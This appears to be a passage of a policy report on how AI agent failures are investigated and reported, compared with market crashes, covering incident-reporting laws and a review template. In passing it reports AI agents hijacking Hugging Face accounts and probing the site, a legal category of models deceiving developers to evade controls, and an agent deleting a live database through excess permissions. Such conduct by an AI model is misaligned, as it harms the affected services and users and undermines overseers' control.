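| Main records | Run transcripts and training data | Launch tests and training changes | The deletion and the user's posts |
| Investigator | Anthropic, with a METR review agreed | OpenAI | Replit |
| Causes named | Open connection, biased reasoning, recklessness | Combined training changes, no test for flattery | Agent's access to live data |
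| Alternatives tested | Replays and a retrained copy | None reported | None in Masad's reply |
| Open to outside checks | One transcript | Behaviour, until the withdrawal | The user's posts |

Anthropic's September assessment examines causes more deeply than any investigation of the Flash Crash could, because Anthropic tested counterfactuals that the regulators and academics could only argue about. Both Anthropic and OpenAI also disclosed management decisions that had looked reasonable but turned out badly, while the SEC's order on Knight contains little about such decisions.

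The reviews have two weaknesses also found in the market cases. Each company controlled nearly all the evidence about its own conduct, much as the CFTC and the exchange controlled the account-level records of 6 May, so outsiders could dispute its conclusions but seldom test them. Repairs also addressed little beyond the most recent failure, as they had at Knight after its loss in 2011. Replit's barrier between databases did not protect PocketOS, whose agent and servers came from other companies.

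Anthropic also handled uncertainty less well in its July account than the regulators had in their May 2010 report. Anthropic published its account a week after its search began, and the regulators published theirs 12 days after the crash. The regulators listed six working hypotheses and findings, while Anthropic favoured one explanation and had to withdraw it six weeks later. Anthropic could have warned the affected organisations and other developers just as quickly by publishing the sequence of events and listing the models' beliefs among the questions still to test.

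## Deciding who investigates, what is published and whether the fixes work

Developers who review their own agents' failures have the best access to the evidence but also the most to lose from it. The two market cases show other ways to organise an investigation, as does aviation, where a safety board looks for causes without deciding who is legally to blame.

### Four ways to organise an investigation

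| | Joint staff inquiry (Flash Crash) | Enforcement settlement (Knight) | Safety board (US aviation) | Developer's self-review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Access to evidence | Could demand records from regulated firms | Could compel records and testimony | Can compel records and take charge of the wreckage | Already holds most of it |
| Independence | From traders, but not from the agencies' own rules | From the firm | From airlines, manufacturers and the regulator | None |
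| Time to main findings | Nearly five months | 14 months | Usually one to two years | Days to months |
| What the public gets | A long report without account-level data | A short order about broken rules | A report and a file of factual evidence | Whatever the company chooses |

The joint inquiry's staff worked for the agencies that had written many of the market's rules and had introduced some fixes before the final report came out. In a statement published by the SEC (2010), the agencies' chairmen said the report "reaffirms the importance of a number of the actions we have taken". Staff who found those fixes useless would have embarrassed their own employers. The agencies did ask the outside advisory committee for recommendations, which it published on 18 February 2011, according to the CFTC.

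A settlement has more force than a report. Knight's settlement required it to pay a fine and hire a consultant. But the regulator only has to show that the firm broke a rule, and the firm has little reason to volunteer anything else.

The US National Transportation Safety Board investigates air accidents but cannot fine anyone or ground an aircraft. Congress separated it from the Department of Transportation in the 1970s so that it could criticise the department freely. Airlines and manufacturers supply experts to its investigations, but they may not send lawyers or insurers. US law bars the use of the board's reports as evidence in lawsuits for damages. The department must reply in writing within 90 days to any recommendation the board sends it, and must give reasons if it refuses.

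A similar board for AI would need the power to have a copy of a model preserved, because the developer may retire the model before a two-year investigation ends. The board would also depend on the developer for some tests, such as Anthropic's retraining of Mythos 5. It would be sensible to let the developer run those tests while the board decides which ones to run, selects the transcripts and publishes the findings. That would avoid the complaint about the Hugging Face inquiry, where OpenAI chose the transcripts for the first two visits.

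### A report that named no single cause

The market for US government bonds, known as Treasuries, also moved very fast on 15 October 2014. Between 9:33 and 9:45 a.m. the yield on the ten-year bond fell by 0.16 percentage points and then climbed back, with no news to explain it. (A bond's yield falls when its price rises.) Staff from the Treasury, the Federal Reserve Board, the New York Fed, the SEC and the CFTC investigated for nine months. Their joint report of July 2015 found no single apparent cause in the data.

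The staff instead described what had been unusual. Weak retail sales figures had come out an hour earlier, trading was very heavy, and the order book had thinned. Fast trading firms accounted for a larger share of trading than usual, and more trades had the same firm on both sides.

This wording gave newspapers no equivalent of "one big, bad trade". The claim that "no single cause is apparent in the data" is also careful, because better data might reveal one. But a list of unusual conditions doesn't show which of them to change, and it can let everyone involved avoid blame.

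The report did lead to one concrete fix. It described gaps in the official data on Treasury trading, and in July 2017 brokers began reporting their Treasury trades to FINRA.

The 2010 report could have used similar wording and still described the large sale. It could have stated that Waddell & Reed's algorithm added heavily to the selling, that other accounts sold about as much, and that nobody could estimate how far prices would have fallen without the algorithm. Headline writers might still have focused on the seller, but only by ignoring the other two points.

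### What AI developers must report

By December 2026 the EU and California had rules on reporting serious AI incidents in force, and New York's were about to start.

| | EU AI Act, Article 73 | EU general-purpose code | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who reports | Providers of high-risk systems | Signatories with the most advanced models | Frontier developers | Frontier developers |
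| Status | High-risk duties delayed to 2027 and 2028 | In use | In force | Starts 1 January 2027 |
| Deadline | 2, 10 or 15 days | 2, 5, 10 or 15 days | 15 days | 72 hours |
| Near misses | No | Only as background to a serious incident | Only some cases of deception | Only some cases of deception |
| Causal analysis | Investigation required | Root cause analysis required | None required | None required |

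The EU AI Act defines a serious incident as one that leads to death or serious damage to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of fundamental rights obligations, or serious harm to property or the environment. Under Article 73, a provider has two days to report a disruption of infrastructure, ten to report a death and 15 for most other cases. It may send an incomplete report first. It must then investigate, and it may not alter the system in a way that could affect later analysis of the causes until it has told the authorities. Without that rule, a developer could retrain a faulty model before anyone had replayed the failure.

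The European Commission's proposed delay for high-risk systems became law in July 2026. The high-risk duties will now apply from 2 December 2027 for uses such as recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in products such as medical devices, according to Paul Weiss' *Next Stop on the Digital Omnibus* (2026). Article 73 will probably produce few reports before then. Even afterwards, recruitment systems and others in the first group will be exempt from the high-risk duties if they were on the market before the deadline and haven't changed substantially since, as Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) explains.

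The EU AI Act's separate rules for general-purpose models took effect in August 2025, and the European Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Overview of the Code of Practice*, 2025). They require providers of the most advanced models to track and report serious incidents. A voluntary code of practice sets out one way to comply. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, notes that regulators will assume a company that follows the code is complying with the Act.

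The code requires more causal detail than any of the other rules. The first report has to describe the chain of events, and the final one must include a root cause analysis that covers the model's outputs, the inputs that led to them and any safeguards that failed. Companies send updates at least every four weeks and the final report within 60 days of resolving the incident. They have five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach, a category that includes cyberattacks. The code defines a near miss as a situation where a serious incident could have happened but did not. Companies don't have to report near misses separately, but they should include data on any that seem connected to a serious incident.

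**SB 53.** California's law applies to developers of "frontier" models, those trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. Sidhu and colleagues quote its four kinds of "critical safety incident":

- someone accesses, changes or steals a model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) without permission, and this results in death or injury;
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm;
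- developers lose control of a model, and this causes death or injury;
- a model deceives its developer to get round controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk.

Only the last of these can apply before anyone is harmed. Developers have 15 days to report an incident, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. According to the text on Counsel Stack, the report has to include only the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, whether it involved internal use of the model, and "a short and plain statement", so developers don't have to explain why the incident happened.

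MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations* (2026) reports that New York replaced much of the original RAISE Act bill with California's text but kept a shorter reporting deadline of 72 hours. The deadline runs from when a developer determines that an incident has occurred, or learns enough to reasonably believe that one has. The maximum fine is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, down from $10 million and $30 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. The fines apply only to developers with revenue above $500 million, so a first fine would be at most 0.2% of a developer's annual revenue.

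The thresholds in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* would exclude both market failures in this report, even if AI agents had caused them. The Act defines a catastrophic risk as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. Knight lost less than $500 million. The Flash Crash briefly erased about $1 trillion in share value, but the Act does not count lost equity value as property damage.

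### How much should developers report?

SB 53 was meant to give officials evidence about AI risks, but it did not require a report when OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face. The state said that the incident did not meet the law's reporting threshold, according to Pho (2026), in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*.

Earlier events might have qualified as near misses under a broader law. OpenAI's agents had hijacked Hugging Face accounts and probed the site for weaknesses as early as May, nearly two months before the main attack (Claims Journal, *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Probed Hugging Face for Weaknesses*, 2026). A duty to report these events could have alerted a regulator or Hugging Face itself, but the reports would have helped only if someone had acted on them. Sabin (2026), in *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out*, writes that OpenAI missed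 several warning signs and failed to act on them. Knight's staff had similarly left 97 e-mails unread.

Counting near misses also makes it easier to tell whether a repair has worked. Suppose a type of agent causes one serious accident every two years and 50 near misses a year. If a developer changes the agent and a year passes without an accident, that is little evidence that the change worked, because there was a 61% chance of such a year anyway (*e*^−0.5, if accidents occur independently). But if near misses drop from 50 to 25, the chance of a fall that large without any real improvement is below one in a thousand. The comparison works only if people keep reporting as diligently as before and the near misses have the same causes as the accidents.

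The main argument against broad reporting is the work involved. If an automated filter wrongly flagged one in 10,000 of the 481 million transcripts Anthropic searched, people would have to check about 48,000 false alarms. At ten minutes each, that would take one person about four years (8,000 hours). A regulator that received every flagged transcript might overlook the few that mattered. Sidhu and colleagues note the burden on both those who report and those who receive the reports, but also the argument that harms that look trivial individually can be severe in total.

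Developers could instead send full reports on serious incidents and short, standard entries on near misses, with detailed follow-up on a sample. In aviation, people have a further incentive to report. NASA, which does not regulate airlines, collects confidential reports of near misses from pilots and others and removes their names. The Federal Aviation Administration generally waives penalties for unintentional violations if the person reported them within ten days. Sidhu and colleagues found no widely adopted equivalent for AI.

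California is considering changes to its AI safety rules. After the hack, OpenAI itself asked the state to strengthen SB 53 (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California*). In September 2026 the governor ordered state agencies to develop safety regulations (Kuang, 2026, *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans*). The resulting recommendations, which are not yet law, include wider incident reporting, mandatory independent testing and a power to order the emergency shutdown of a model (Governor of California, 2026, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*). Ziosi and colleagues (2026, *Trust but Verify*) also want California to make sure the government gets enough information about serious incidents and to work out early how to sort incoming reports.

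Officials can still investigate an incident that falls below a reporting threshold. California subpoenaed OpenAI after the Hugging Face breach, according to Abdullahi's *California Subpoenas OpenAI Over AI Cybersecurity Risks* (2026). But officials can issue a subpoena only if they already know that something happened.

### Publication, secrecy and liability

California and New York exempt incident reports from public-records requests. Officials will instead publish anonymised summaries each year, starting in 2027 in California and 2028 in New York. There are so few frontier developers that a summary detailed enough to explain a failure could easily identify the company. Officials will therefore probably leave out much of what other developers would want to know.

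Companies have good reasons to keep some details secret. A report may describe a flaw that attackers could still use, or name a victim who doesn't want publicity. Staff may also be less frank if they expect a lawyer to quote them. But outsiders can find mistakes only in what they can read, and other developers may be running agents with the same fault. A company could publish the sequence of events immediately, hold back technical details until the flaw is fixed, and give a vetted investigator everything from the start.

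Liability has to be addressed separately, because an exemption from public-records requests does not by itself stop someone who sues a developer from asking a court for the developer's copy. A developer that writes "our training contributed to this" may therefore help the people suing it. The RAISE Act creates no new right to sue and still lets developers argue that someone else was responsible, but neither provision gives a developer any benefit for being candid.

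An AI version of aviation's rule could protect an independent board's conclusions from use as evidence but leave the logs available. A victim could still prove negligence from the logs, though at greater expense, because the victim's own experts would have to repeat the board's analysis. Protecting a developer's self-review in the same way would be harder to justify, since the developer could put its most damaging admissions in the protected document.

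### Did the market repairs work?

US regulators adopted four main repairs after the failures of 2010 and 2012.

| Repair | Weakness it addressed | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Stub-quote ban, December 2010 | Trades at one cent | Market makers must quote within a set distance of the best price, 8% for many large shares |
| Market Access Rule, adopted November 2010 | Brokers sending unchecked orders | Automatic limits before orders reach an exchange |
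| Price bands, phased in from April 2013 | Sudden falls in single shares | No trades outside a band around the recent average price, and a five-minute pause if the price stays at the edge |
| Regulation SCI, adopted November 2014 | Faults in exchanges' and other central systems | Testing, backup plans and reports of failures to the SEC |

The Market Access Rule was already in force when Knight's router failed, so adopting a rule is no evidence that firms have made the fixes it requires. Regulation SCI covers exchanges and certain large trading venues but not ordinary brokers, so it would not have applied to Knight's router.

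The price bands had their hardest test on 24 August 2015. After steep falls in Chinese shares, the Dow dropped more than 1,000 points within minutes of the opening. The SEC's staff later counted 1,278 trading pauses in 471 securities, most of them ETFs. No shares traded at one cent, as Accenture's had in 2010, so the bands and the stub-quote ban seem to have worked as regulators intended. But some ETFs fell more than 30% while the shares they held fell much less.

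The pauses were part of the problem. When some of an ETF's holdings were paused, its market makers could not value the ETF or hedge reliably, so they offered less or withdrew. The ETF then hit its own band and paused too.

Limits on reopening prices could also keep a wrong price in place. Suppose an ETF's holdings are worth $93 a share but it reopens at $70, and each later reopening can be at most 10% higher than the one before. The next three reopening prices can be at most $77, $84.70 and $93.17. If each pause lasts five minutes, the price takes at least 15 minutes to get back to $93. Exchanges later changed their procedures so that a pause continues, and the allowed range widens, until enough buyers and sellers agree on a price.

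The CFTC and SEC had suspected trouble with hedging as early as May 2010. The bands limited how far the price of an individual security could fall, but they did not protect the link between an ETF's price and the prices of its holdings. Trading pauses could break that link. A test that paused 50 of a fund's holdings in a simulated market might have exposed the weakness before 2015.

Some fixes were never made. According to the Congressional Research Service, the SEC's chair told staff in June 2014 to develop a rule against disruptive short-term trading when liquidity is most vulnerable. Ten years later the SEC had not adopted such a rule.

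On 2 May 2022 a Citigroup trader in London meant to sell shares worth $58 million but entered 58 million in the quantity field, which created an order worth $444 billion. Citigroup's controls blocked $255 billion of it. The other $189 billion went to an execution algorithm, which sold $1.4 billion of shares on European exchanges before the trader cancelled the order. Several European share indices fell briefly.

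A pop-up had shown the trader 711 warnings, but only the first 18 lines were visible without scrolling, and the trader could dismiss all the warnings without reading them. In 2024 two British regulators fined Citigroup's businesses a total of £61.6 million, and Germany's regulator fined one of them about €13 million. The British regulators criticised the lack of a hard block on the whole order. A $10 billion limit would have blocked the order, which was about 44 times that size. Companies that ask a person to approve an AI agent's actions risk the same failure if the person can approve hundreds of actions with one click.

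### A template for a review

The earlier example of an agent that deleted a shop's live database shows what a useful review might contain. Some of the entries come from the investigators' replays, and the rest are invented.

| Entry | Example |
|---|---|
| Established finding | The agent deleted the database through an account that could delete anything |
| Well-supported finding | The wrong label made deletion more likely: 12 of 20 replays with it, 2 of 20 without |
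| Possible finding | The agent's training made it favour finishing the task over checking the traffic figures |
| Rejected hypothesis | An intruder changed the label. The edit history shows that an employee did |
| Data gap | The model's provider supplied only a summary of the reasoning |
| Fix and the factor it addresses | Limit the account to test databases, because of the excess permission |
| Test of the fix | 300 replays without a deletion, including some where another account's password is within reach |
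| Reopening | 1 March 2027, or earlier if the model changes or a similar deletion occurs |

A finding is "established" here if the records show it directly, "well supported" if a test or independent evidence backs it, and "possible" if it fits the facts but nobody has tested it. Anthropic's withdrawn July explanation would have counted as "possible".

The review should include rejected hypotheses and the evidence against them, as the regulators' report of May 2010 did, so that others can challenge the rejection. Listing the data gaps shows readers where a new record could change the conclusions. The European code already calls for companies to note in their reports any required information they don't yet have.

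The number of replays should depend on the failure rate the company can accept. An agent that fails 1% of the time has about a 5% chance of completing 300 replays without failing, so after 300 clean replays the company can be fairly confident that the rate is below 1% under the conditions it tested. Someone other than the engineer who made the fix should choose those conditions, or the test may cover only the failure that already happened, as Knight's repairs did in 2011.

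The date for reopening the case matters because companies often close a review when they finish the repair. The European code counts an incident as "resolved" once the company has adopted corrective measures. The final report is due within 60 days of that, which may be before anyone knows whether the measures work. A later review could compare the number of near misses before and after the repair, check whether staff have bypassed the new limit, and rerun the replays on whichever model the agent now uses.
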